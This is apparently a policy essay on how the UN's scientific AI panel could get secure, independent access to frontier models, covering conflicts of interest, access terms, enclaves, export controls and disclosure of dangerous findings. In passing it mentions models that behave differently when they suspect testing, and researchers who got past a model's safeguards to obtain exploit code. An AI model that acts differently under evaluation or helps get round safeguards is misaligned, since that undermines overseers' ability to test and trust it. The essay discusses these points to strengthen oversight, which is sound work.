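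Independent testers would need the developer's permission to test a closed model, whereas anyone can buy glyphosate and feed it to rats. A long-term rat study is expensive and takes about two years. Testing the model is cheap, but the company controls access to it and can withdraw a version at any time. A panel that relies on a company's result should therefore ask the company to keep that exact version available to independent testers, at least until the next report.

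A new test also can't show what a company knew at the time. Only its records would show that it ran a test five times and reported the best result, or that its staff saw a problem months before release. The Cochrane reviewers discovered some trials only by going through documents, and another trial of the drug would not have revealed them.

An assessor who reruns a safety test may also get misleading results if the model suspects it is being tested and behaves differently. Records of how the model behaved with real customers may then be better evidence than a new experiment, and the company holds those records.

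## Independence from companies and from governments

A company that gives an assessment body access to a model or to its files gains some influence over the assessment, even if no one there wants it. The company can offer the version that did best in its own tests, and it can choose when to offer it. The UN Panel publishes shortly before the Global Dialogue, so every developer knows months ahead when the members will be writing. A company with a troublesome model could delay access until the text is final, or until its engineers have fixed the worst faults.

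The need to renew access can weaken a panel's independence even if the company never threatens to withdraw it. Suppose a panel gets access for a year and builds a chapter of its first report around it. Readers come to expect that chapter, and the staff learn the company's tools. If the company declines to renew, the next report will be thinner than the last. The writers know that the company will decide a few months after publication, so where a sentence could fairly go either way, they have a reason to choose the milder version.

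Confidentiality causes a different problem, because members who have read a private result can't forget it. Suppose the published evidence suggests that a model rarely ignores its instructions, but a confidential file shows that it often does. The panel would mislead readers if it wrote that the risk looks low, but if it wrote that the risk is high, it couldn't show why and might break its confidentiality agreement. It would probably write something vague or leave the subject out, and readers could no longer tell what its silence on any other subject meant.

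Access can also distort comparisons between models if only some companies grant it. Suppose two models each comply with 6% of dangerous requests. One developer lets the panel run the test, and the panel reports 6%. The other refuses and publishes its own figure of 2%, based on a narrower definition of compliance. The first model now looks three times as dangerous as the second, and its developer may not cooperate again. Any report that compared evidence from private access with public evidence would run this risk.

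Even without access, a panel depends on developers, because they decide which tests to publish, on which models and when. Maria Ressa, the Panel's co-chair, made this point when she launched the Preliminary Report. She said that developers can see how their systems behave in the real world and "everyone else gets what they choose to share," according to the United Nations transcript. Without signing an agreement with anyone, the Panel relied on Anthropic and one of its partners for its account of Mythos. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, calls this a "closed circle."

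The reply is right about who controls the evidence. But private access, unlike reading a published paper, puts the assessors under an obligation to the company and gives them evidence that their readers can't check. It can also reduce their dependence on the company if they choose the tests themselves. Whether access makes a panel more or less independent therefore depends on the terms and on how well the panel already manages its own conflicts of interest.

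### The UN Panel's members and donors

Governments argued over how much influence states should have on the UN Panel, but they broadly agreed on protecting it from large technology companies. Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that they can do so. Four of the forty members work mainly for large US technology firms, and some of those firms face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees.

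The Panel works by broad consensus, and Ressa described the Preliminary Report as "the minimum we all agree on." The four members, out of forty, can therefore have more influence by objecting to a sentence than they would in a vote. There is no public evidence that they did so. They presumably also know things about frontier models that the other 36 members don't.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI names four donors, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation established with money from eBay's founder. The secretariat thanks them for financial and in-kind contributions and says the Panel could not have done its work without them. It doesn't give amounts or say which contributions were in kind. Tucker and colleagues call the arrangement awkward for a body that warns about the concentration of AI power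 in a few rich countries and firms, but say it isn't evidence of capture. Money with no link to the technology industry is scarce in this field. Tech Policy Press, which published their criticism, disclosed beneath it that it had also received grants from the Omidyar Network.

A more serious allegation followed in September. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, Ahmed (2026) alleged that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it assesses. According to the headline in Byline Times, a British news outlet, the UN acknowledged "conflicts", but as of early December 2026 the UN does not appear to have published its own reply. It is therefore unclear whether the UN conceded only that some members have interests to declare or something worse. A tie to a company's funder is less direct than a job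 at the company, and how much it matters depends on who has the tie, how much money is involved, and whether the funder still stands to gain from the company's success.

The UN's general position predates the allegation. According to its FAQ, members must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. As UN "experts on mission", they have also promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source.

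The public has so far learned little from the duty to disclose. The Preliminary Report contains no declarations by individual members. The resolution didn't create a committee to review declarations, and it didn't state when a member must stand aside. Oweke says the Panel's bureau, made up of the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs, has to write such rules itself. The members are unpaid, according to Citizen Portal's summary of a UN briefing, so most will continue to depend on another employer. At that briefing, a UN official expected the Panel and private research labs to engage with each other, with safeguards against conflicts of interest.

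Panel members can have interests other than a salary from a technology firm. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists Yoshua Bengio as co-president of LawZero, an AI safety research organisation. LawZero started in June 2025 with $30 million, and its backers included the Future of Life Institute, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the research organisation of Google's former chair Eric Schmidt, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Launches Nonprofit to Develop Safe AI*. A register of interests should list his role and this funding, whether or not they are related to the ties that Byline Times alleged. Access to frontier models would make such interests a more pressing concern, because a developer could reasonably ask whether the head of another AI organisation should see its unreleased models.

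### Proposals for managing interests

Other scientific bodies differ widely in how much they disclose about their experts' interests. Tucker and colleagues rank the European Medicines Agency among the most open, with a searchable database of each expert's declaration. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and in reports. The climate panel's authors declare their interests confidentially to a standing committee. Tucker and colleagues want the UN Panel to publish itemised declarations, which seems right for a group of forty.

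They don't think disclosure is enough. They also want a standing committee on conflicts of interest, rules on when a member must withdraw from a decision, and attention to balance in the teams that write each part. They want the Panel to publish summaries of its meetings, the evidence people submit to it, and its answers to expert comments.

Recusal would be fairly easy to apply to a single company. For example, an employee of Google would not draft a passage on Google's models. If the Panel had direct access to models, the rule would also have to cover rivals' models, since Anthropic would be unlikely to show an unreleased system to someone who works for a competitor. The four industry members would then have to recuse themselves from most of the work on closed models. The Panel would lose some expertise, but developers would probably be more willing to talk to the remaining members.

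The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) takes a stricter view, and wrote to the European Commission about the scientific panel under the EU's AI Act. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) argues that AI companies have invested heavily in capturing academia, and that only a panel without any conflicts of interest can be impartial. The concern about academia is reasonable, and a rule covering only members' current employers would not address it. But a ban on all conflicts would also exclude many of the people who could interpret a developer's files. The EU panel advises a regulator that can demand documents, so it can perhaps be stricter than a UN body that has to ask for them.

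Tucker and colleagues propose that donors pay into a common or ring-fenced fund, so that no government's contribution is tied to a particular output. This would weaken the link between a donor and a chapter, but the Panel would still rely on very few donors. If the four donors had contributed equally, losing one would cut the Panel's donated budget by a quarter.

Donated access can't be pooled the way money can. A euro from Spain can pay for any chapter, but free use of Claude is only good for studying or using Claude, so donated access is always earmarked. The Panel could limit the problem by buying ordinary accounts with pooled money and asking for free access only where a company sells nothing equivalent, such as internal test reports or a model without safeguards. If the UN treated donated access as a voluntary contribution, which has to be public, each gift would appear on the donor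 list, preferably with its conditions.

The last proposal is to separate the scientific work from the secretariat, which sits in a UN office with its own policy agenda. This separation partly exists already, since the three editors from the United Nations University answer to the Panel on the substance of the text and to their university only on administration. The published assurance doesn't mention the nine rapporteurs from other UN bodies, and it doesn't address access to models. The risk there is that the office that raises the Panel's funds would also negotiate with developers, and might hesitate to upset a potential donor.

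### What company reviewers do for the Safety Report

Companies can comment on the Safety Report's text before publication. Bengio and colleagues list 18 industry reviewers for the 2026 edition, including the large American developers, the consultancy Deloitte, the South Korean firms Naver and LG AI Research, and Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan language-technology company. The civil-society reviewers also include an industry group, NASSCOM, which is the trade association of India's technology companies.

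These reviewers can suggest changes but can't insist on them. Under the principles the UK government published for the first report, the chair has the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. If the advisers nominated by states still disagree with a near-final draft, they can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix, but the principles don't give companies this right.

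Having companies review drafts is reasonable as long as they provide no access that they could later withdraw. If Anthropic or OpenAI also supplied the evidence for a chapter, the writers would be weighing comments from a company whose cooperation they needed for the next edition. The acknowledgements name the companies but don't list the changes each requested. If a company also grants access, publishing its comments and the writers' answers would let readers judge whether the chapter had become milder between drafts, and why.

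Governments have a similar double role. The UK AI Security Institute houses part of the secretariat, which coordinated edits to the first report after state advisers gave feedback. The institute also needs developers' cooperation for its own testing. A chapter critical of developers could strain that cooperation, even though the institute's testers did not write it. The chair's final authority protects against the resulting pressure on the report, but this safeguard relies heavily on one person.

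### Members from 37 countries

When the General Assembly appointed the Panel, Secretary-General António Guterres said the Panel would let all states "engage on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity (Euronews, 2026). The UN also promises to give every government the finished assessment at the same time. Neither statement covers whether all the Panel's members would see the same evidence.

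The Panel's forty members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany, and one each from Russia and Iran. An American developer, or its government, is unlikely to treat them all alike. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two of its models, the Kurdish news network Rudaw reported. Anthropic switched the models off worldwide for 18 days. If the company had instead admitted only Americans, the order would have shut out all but two of the Panel's members, going by the nationalities the Panel lists. The restrictions ended on 30 June, the day before the Panel launched its report, so anyone writing a chapter that relied on those models would have lost access in the final weeks.

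If only some members could see the material, the Panel would have to decide what the other members' agreement meant. It could let the cleared members write the finding and ask the rest to trust them, but "broad consensus" would then mean less in that chapter than elsewhere. Naming the members who had examined the evidence would be more honest, but a government whose national had been denied access would still have a good reason to ignore the chapter.

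Alternatively, the Panel could refuse to use any material that isn't open to all forty members. This would treat them equally, but a company or its government could then keep material out of the report by refusing access to just one member. A third option, probably the least bad, is for no member to see the raw material and for outside testers to give all forty the same written findings. The members would then be equally informed, though none of them could check the testers' work directly.

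Unequal treatment would matter most to countries that build no frontier models. The Panel counts 59 notable AI models produced by American institutions in 2025, 35 by Chinese institutions, and 13 by the rest of the world. It also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. For many of them, the Panel is one of the few places where a scientist from their region helps decide which findings count as established. If a Ugandan or Chilean member had to rely on an American colleague's word for a finding about an American model, the Panel would reproduce the dependence it describes.

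McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that if dominant firms supply the UN's proposed global fund for AI with computing power, models and expertise, poorer countries may gain access to AI but remain reliant on the companies that control it. A panel that studies these firms with tools they have donated could become dependent in the same way. His remedy, redistributing control over AI infrastructure, is far beyond a scientific panel's power, but his argument is a good reason to be suspicious of access that a company can withdraw.

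The nationality of the companies matters too. Suppose three American developers opened their files to the Panel and no Chinese developer did. Chinese officials might say the Panel was repeating what American companies said about themselves, while American officials could complain that it had exposed faults only in American models. Ressa wants the report to be usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila", and either complaint would make that harder.

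### Terms that would protect the assessors

Assessors should choose their own tests and be able to request any version of a model in use, whether inside the company or outside it. Otherwise the developer will tend to offer the tests and versions it expects to go well. But assessors can request only the versions they know about, and a developer can usually see what they type into its systems. It could guess the subject of a chapter from their questions and prepare its defence, or patch a fault they found before the report is published. A dated copy of the model that the developer promises not to change would help prevent such patching, but assessors still couldn't request versions kept secret from them.

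To protect the Panel's right to publish, an access agreement most needs a deadline for the company's review. A company can fairly ask to check a draft for factual errors and for details that would help an attacker. Without a time limit, however, it could block publication by replying slowly, because the Panel has to publish before a fixed meeting. The agreement could give the company 20 working days, for example, and treat silence as consent. It should also cover at least two reports, so that access doesn't come up for renewal after every critical chapter. Assessors might still soften a chapter to preserve the relationship, which no contract can prevent.

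Someone also has to decide whether a redaction is justified. The company knows best which information is sensitive, but it also has the strongest motive to exaggerate how sensitive it is. METR's agreement with Anthropic, which let METR disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, is a sensible minimum. An outside reviewer who could read the deleted passages would be better, but developers and governments from several countries would have to agree on one.

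A public log of redactions and refusals would show readers where the gaps are. Each entry could give the date, the company, the kind of material requested, the answer and the reason, and could state whether a conclusion in the report depends on what is missing. The log has to include granted requests too, because otherwise a company that agreed to 18 requests out of 20 would look worse than one that was never asked. Even with a complete log, readers wouldn't know what the missing evidence contains, and a company may have good reasons for refusing a badly framed request.

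Treating companies equally would address the problem of the two models that both failed 6% of the time. The assessors would send every developer the same request on the same day, with the same definitions and deadline. If some refused, the assessors would compare models only on evidence they had for all of them, and would discuss the private results separately, without rankings. This would remove most of the penalty for cooperating.

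The Panel can't make companies accept its access terms, and if the terms must be identical for all, they tend to be limited to what the most reluctant company will sign. If one developer refuses to share internal test reports, the Panel must either give up those reports from every company or treat companies differently. It would do better to make the same request of every company under the same publication rules, accept whatever each agrees to, and publish how the agreements differ.

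## Keeping shared models and findings secure

Even a developer that accepted all of those terms would want to know what happens if something leaks. Whoever steals the weights can run the model without safeguards indefinitely, because the developer can't recall a copy. A dangerous output, such as working attack code, can be passed on and do harm without further access to the model. Leaked trade secrets mostly help competitors. An unpatched weakness, whether in the model's own safeguards or in someone else's software that the model has examined, stays dangerous until somebody fixes it. The assessor also needs to keep its test questions secret.

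| What could leak | Where the risk starts | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | An ordinary account | Hide the questions from the developer |
| Unpatched weaknesses | An ordinary account, and more so with the filters off | Fix first, publish afterwards |
| Dangerous outputs | AL1, where the safeguards are off | Let few people see the raw answers |
| Trade secrets | AL2, and more so at AL3 | Reading rooms and redaction |
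| Weights | Only if a copy leaves the developer | Keep them where they are |

Charnock and colleagues point out that output probabilities, which come with AL2, can let an evaluator work out a model's size and parts of its design. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Company documents vary widely in sensitivity. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) rates information about a company's structure, such as who is responsible for which risk, as a fairly low security risk and technical material about the models as the highest.

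A panel could get almost everything it would want without a copy of the weights. Internal test reports and interviews don't involve them. Even white-box methods can work remotely if the developer runs the assessor's code on its own machines and sends back the results. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, call this "de facto white-box" access. The developer has to spend staff time building the interface, but the weights stay on its machines.

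### Remote queries and supervised rooms

The simplest arrangement is a remote connection to a model on the developer's machines. It protects the weights well and costs little. The developer can issue accounts that expire, limit each one to what its holder needs, and log what everyone does.

Remote access protects the assessor much less, because the developer receives every question in plain text. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company began keeping customers' data for 30 days when it released the model, so that it could study attempts to get around the safeguards. A developer can promise not to store an assessor's questions or train on them, but the assessor has to take its word on both this and which model is answering. Questions could also enter training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues,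 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training of roughly half of 31 models. A panel that reports once a year could write new questions each time instead of reusing old ones, but good questions are expensive to produce, and changing them makes it harder to compare results between years.

Alternatively, the assessors could go to the developer and work on its computers in a supervised room, leaving their own devices outside. Charnock and colleagues list escorts, staff screening and on-site reading rooms among the safeguards that other industries use routinely. This seems a good way to read internal test reports, since the company keeps the only copy. It does little to protect the test questions, which the assessors still have to enter into the company's computers. They must also trust the company to show them everything relevant.

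Tlaie and Farrell describe on-site evaluation as the preferred format but call it "currently unfeasible". No one seems to have published a trial of a supervised room built for testing a frontier model. The nearest case is METR's stay in Anthropic's offices. Such a stay is practical for full-time evaluators in the same country, but a professor in Kampala or Santiago can't easily spend a month in San Francisco.

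### Isolated computing environments

A secure enclave is an isolated computing environment that can hide each side's secrets from the other. Its chip encrypts everything in memory with a key that even the owner of the computer can't read. The manufacturer also gives each chip secret numbers, which the chip uses to sign a report on the software it is running. The report contains a hash, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the software. Any change to the software changes the hash.

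Before a test, the developer and the assessor each check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on. The developer then sends in the weights and the assessor sends in the questions, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down. If the assessor needs to write code that works with the model, the developer can supply a dummy version of the model to practise on.

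In 2024, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, ran the first trial of this method. They used stand-ins, testing GPT-2, an old open-weight model, on five rows of a biology dataset. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the evaluation took under two hours once setup was complete.

In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported the first trial in which both the developer and the evaluators had real secrets. Google DeepMind provided a lightweight model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an AI auditing non-profit, brought questions that no model had processed before, on subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own set on harmful content in a Singaporean context. Neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could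 not see the questions or the answers, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit whose software coordinated the trial.

The encryption adds less than 5% to the computing cost. Trask and colleagues found that the main obstacle was legal agreements and code review, which would be hard for a panel with a small secretariat to manage.

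An assessor who uses an enclave still has to trust the companies behind it, because its protection fails if the company that runs the computers and the company that made the chips work together against the user. In the 2026 trial, Google ran the computers, owned the model and operated the service that checked the chip's signed report. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, so AVERI went ahead knowing that it couldn't have all of it inspected. The trial therefore protected AVERI much better against carelessness by Google than against dishonesty. A panel could reduce this problem by asking for a cloud company with no stake in the model, if the developer were willing to send its weights there.

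The method also has yet to be shown on the largest models, which need many chips working together. The model in the trial ran on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Both sides must also approve the code before it runs. That suits a fixed list of questions, but an assessor who sees something odd needs new approval to follow it up.

Hiding the questions from the developer also keeps it from noticing if a dishonest evaluator uses a model without safeguards to plan a real cyberattack. An enclave that released only totals would reduce this danger, but AVERI's staff had to read the answers to judge them. For the most hazardous subjects, it probably makes sense to use an enclave only with testers whom the developer would trust anyway.

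The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed in March 2026 to research the method with OpenMined (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). But an enclave doesn't settle who may legally use a model, which may be the harder problem for a panel with members from 37 countries.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively. Three days later, it received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone for 18 days.

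The government had learned of a report that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts made the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The company also says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

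A second letter on 26 June let some organisations use Mythos 5 again, but Fortune (2026) reported that it didn't mention any change for Fable 5. For a few days, the version with fewer safeguards was back in limited use while the safer one remained unavailable. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more ordinary programming tasks by mistake. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

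The order's legal basis was shaky. One rule Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners from every country. It also treated sending questions to a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had said the opposite about cloud software in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and that a bill before Congress would grant the power its letter relied on. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. A panel planning its access can't rely on the courts, though, because even an unlawful order could easily stay in force past a drafting deadline.

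### Export rules and the Panel's members

US export law also applies inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner there counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a Russian member of the UN Panel examined a model's weights in a supervised room in San Francisco, this could count as an export to Russia. The rule exempts US citizens and lawful permanent residents, so it wouldn't apply to a Russian member with a green card.

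According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, handing over weights probably counts as a release of technology under export law, while asking a model questions probably doesn't. This is another reason to leave the weights where they are. It also affects where to put an enclave, because holding an American model's weights in Geneva looks much more like an ordinary export than holding them in Virginia. Export rules don't cover software that is already widely available, so open-weight models should cause the Panel much less trouble.

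The second June letter suggests how a government could give an international body access. It removed the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex "and their foreign national employees", as quoted by Tech Policy Press. Commerce could in principle add a panel to such a list, and checking forty known people would be far easier than checking millions of customers. But the organisations that regained Mythos 5 in June were American. The Panel's members also aren't UN employees, so an exemption would have to name them or cover "experts on mission".

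US export rules are still changing. Since 19 November 2026, data centres have needed a US licence to give companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries significant remote use of advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule covers chips, not models, and a few panel members asking questions would hardly count as significant use. But it shows that the government now regulates some remote use as well as physical shipments.

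Being a US ally doesn't guarantee access. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release, although similar American organisations did, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Nobody has confirmed the reason.

### Vetting forty people

United Nations records show that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the UN Panel. The published account doesn't mention security vetting, which members didn't need for reading public papers. At the appointment vote, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving the expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. A developer deciding who can access an unreleased model would probably raise similar concerns about more than one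 country.

Security clearance normally comes from a national government, which can check a person's finances, contacts and travel. The United States, China, Russia and Iran seem unlikely to all accept the same check. Vetting also can't rule out later pressure on an honest panel member, whose government may want to know what they saw.

The number of people with access matters as well as their nationality. If each person who holds a confidential file has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, whether through carelessness, hacking or intent, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five holders (1 − 0.99^5) and about 33% with forty. The 1% is only an illustration, and the calculation is valid only if the risks are independent, which they aren't if everyone stores the file on the same network.

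The UN's own network would be a poor place to keep shared models and findings. In 2019 hackers broke into dozens of servers at UN offices in Geneva and Vienna, and the public found out only in January 2020, when the news organisation The New Humanitarian reported it. A panel that wanted developers' trust would do better to hold no raw files.

Auditors can also limit the damage from a leak by dividing the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes arrangements where different auditors examine different parts of a company, so no single person sees everything. If outside testers worked this way and reported equally to all the Panel's members, the Panel would not need a common clearance system.

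### How nuclear and chemical inspectors keep secrets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has handled sensitive industrial information for decades. So has the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants as well as military sites.

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement includes a version of the supervised room. It lets a state keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, where inspectors go to read it, but the state must keep it available in case they need to look again. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and a commission handles disputes over breaches. During some inspections, the host may cover equipment or log off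 computers unrelated to the inspectors' question.

Neither system requires all parties to trust one another. A state can refuse particular nuclear inspectors in advance, and the agency sends others. This precedent is an awkward fit for an AI panel because the General Assembly appoints each of the Panel's members, so they are not interchangeable as inspectors are. It fits a pool of outside testers much better.

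The secrecy rules also have gaps. The OPCW isn't liable if a staff member leaks a company's secrets, and its staff have legal immunity, which the director-general may waive in serious cases. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for an AI treaty, combines confidentiality duties for staff with criminal penalties for leaks. A UN panel couldn't impose such penalties itself.

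Both agencies are backed by treaties. States that join the chemical weapons ban must pass laws that bind their companies, so a chemical firm admits inspectors because its own government requires it to. The IAEA's powers depend more on what each state has agreed to. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, is voluntary. Enforcement can still fail when governments fall out, but firms and states tolerate inspections partly because the secrecy rules are binding too. The UN Panel, by contrast, has no power to demand information and no agreed rules for protecting it.

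Such rules take a long time to negotiate. The IAEA agreed on its standard inspection terms only in the early 1970s, about 13 years after its founding, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets.

Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges or measure traces of uranium to check whether a state is keeping its commitments, without learning how to build a weapon. There is no such measurement for what an AI model can do, and the records from testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon may themselves be dangerous. Nuclear inspection agencies also report mainly to governments and can keep the details confidential, while an assessment body has to publish its findings.

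### Reporting a dangerous capability

Suppose outside testers find that a model can guide a novice through making a toxin. A public report could show governments how serious the problem is by describing the general type of task, how many people tried it, how many succeeded, and how a similar group did with only a search engine. It could leave out the toxin, the prompts and the steps where the model's help mattered most, so that someone planning to poison people would learn little from it except which model to try. It may be worth withholding the model's name too until the developer has improved its safeguards.

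Comparison with other models is essential, since the main argument over Fable 5 was about whether it had done anything that others couldn't. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each method of bypassing safeguards by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The company designed the scale to decide how quickly to respond, but a panel could also use it to decide how much to publish, since leaving out a technique that is already widely available online protects nobody.

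When a panel should publish details of a problem depends on whether anyone can fix it. Security researchers who find a software flaw commonly tell the maker first and allow about 90 days for a fix before they publish. A panel's testers could do the same, and the report could give details of flaws that the makers have already fixed. Human vulnerability to a toxin can't be fixed in the same way, so every edition of the report should leave out the toxin's details.

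Deciding whom to tell first about a finding is harder for the UN than for a company. Anthropic has promised to notify US officials of significant bypasses and to send them its threat reports before publication. The UN Panel could hardly warn the US government weeks before Brazil's or Kenya's, but a confidential warning to 193 governments wouldn't stay confidential for long. It would probably be least bad for the testers to first tell whoever can fix the problem, with a deadline, and for the Panel then to give every government the same limited account at once. If the danger is immediate, the testers should raise the alarm themselves rather than wait for an annual report.

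Readers would still have to accept a finding without its full evidence. The testers could make this easier by publishing a hash of the complete evidence file on the day the report appears. If a court or a later panel obtained the file years later, it could recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody had changed the evidence since. A matching hash wouldn't prove that the testers were right, so a second team with the same access should repeat the most important tests before the Panel relies on the results.

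## Whether developers and their governments would agree

Developers already let national institutes and a few private groups test their models before release, so the danger of leaks does not rule out access altogether. Some companies have given these testers far more access than other companies have.

### Who has had access

Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the US institute, CAISI, in 2024. Both agreements are still in effect on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. NIST does not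 mention publishing the results, and it lists a clear government understanding of "the state of international AI competition" among the aims. CAISI is therefore unlikely to share what it learns with a panel that has Chinese and Russian members.

Britain's access is less secure. At a public session in February 2026, Adam Beaumont, director of the UK AI Security Institute, described its testing of models before and after release. He said he wanted a wide range of independent evaluators to develop alongside the institute, as auditors did in accounting (transcript in Digital Watch, *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of*, 2026). But the institute reportedly missed testing Mythos 5.1 in September, then tested Mythos 5.2 before its release.

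| Developer | Outside access on record, 2025–26 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | US and UK institutes; Apollo, briefly; METR, for eleven weeks in 2026 |
| OpenAI | US institute, under its 2024 agreement; METR, before the release of GPT-5 |
| Google DeepMind | US institute, under its May 2026 agreement; AVERI and Singapore's institute, on one small released model |
| Microsoft and xAI | US institute, under their May 2026 agreements |
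| Meta | Not among the five companies with US agreements named in May 2026 |
| DeepSeek and other Chinese open-weight developers | Anyone can test the released weights |

Chinese developers' willingness to give access is harder to judge. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 largely by downloading them, so it didn't need the company's consent. There appears to be no public record of a Chinese developer giving a foreign institute an unreleased model or internal test results. The Chinese government sees more, because since 2023 it has required many chatbots to undergo a security assessment before they open to the public.

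There appears to be no public record of any developer offering a model or unpublished test results to the UN Panel or the Safety Report's writers. The closest companies have come is commenting on drafts of the Safety Report.

### The Mythos release

In April 2026 Anthropic thought its model Claude Mythos was too dangerous to sell openly, although many people wanted it. The model had found thousands of software flaws unknown to the software's makers, and attackers could have used the same skill against banks or power grids. Anthropic therefore gave it to a small group of firms so that they could repair their systems first. *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the initial recipients were all American technology companies. Anthropic also briefed the US government and began giving some departments access, even though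 it was fighting the Pentagon in court.

Everyone else had to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos. The Bank of England pressed the company on behalf of British banks, and announced that Anthropic had assured it the banks would start to get access within about a week. The model unexpectedly dominated the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Washington. Regulators and executives, particularly in Europe, said they did not yet have access to it or fully understand how many weaknesses it had uncovered.

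Bengio, who had become co-chair of the UN Panel six weeks earlier, objected that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else". He asked about the companies and countries that had been left out, and called for an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration to oversee such decisions. Nolan does not report that Bengio asked for access on the Panel's behalf.

Anthropic's choice of first recipients can reasonably be defended, because they maintain software that much of the world uses and their repairs also protected people in countries that got no access. But nobody outside the company could check whether it had picked the right firms, and Bengio complained mainly about who decided.

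A scientific panel would do badly under Anthropic's criterion because it has no systems to repair. It also lacks the Bank of England's standing with banks, which do have systems to repair. For its July account of Mythos, the Panel could have used information that is much safer to share than the model, such as the number of flaws at each level of severity that software makers had confirmed.

### What a developer would gain and lose

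Company leaders have started to publicly ask for outside scrutiny. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, links to posts in which the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceX (which owns xAI) call for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. The companies stand to gain credibility, because customers and regulators have little reason to trust a safety claim that only the seller has checked.

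The signatories want evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, full editorial control, and protection from retaliatory lawsuits. They also want no payment to depend on the findings. Under these terms, a company could redact only for a limited time and to protect particular interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. METR's agreement with Anthropic gave the company wider rights to redact. A company may therefore support evaluators in principle without accepting these terms, and may be even less willing to accept them for a UN body.

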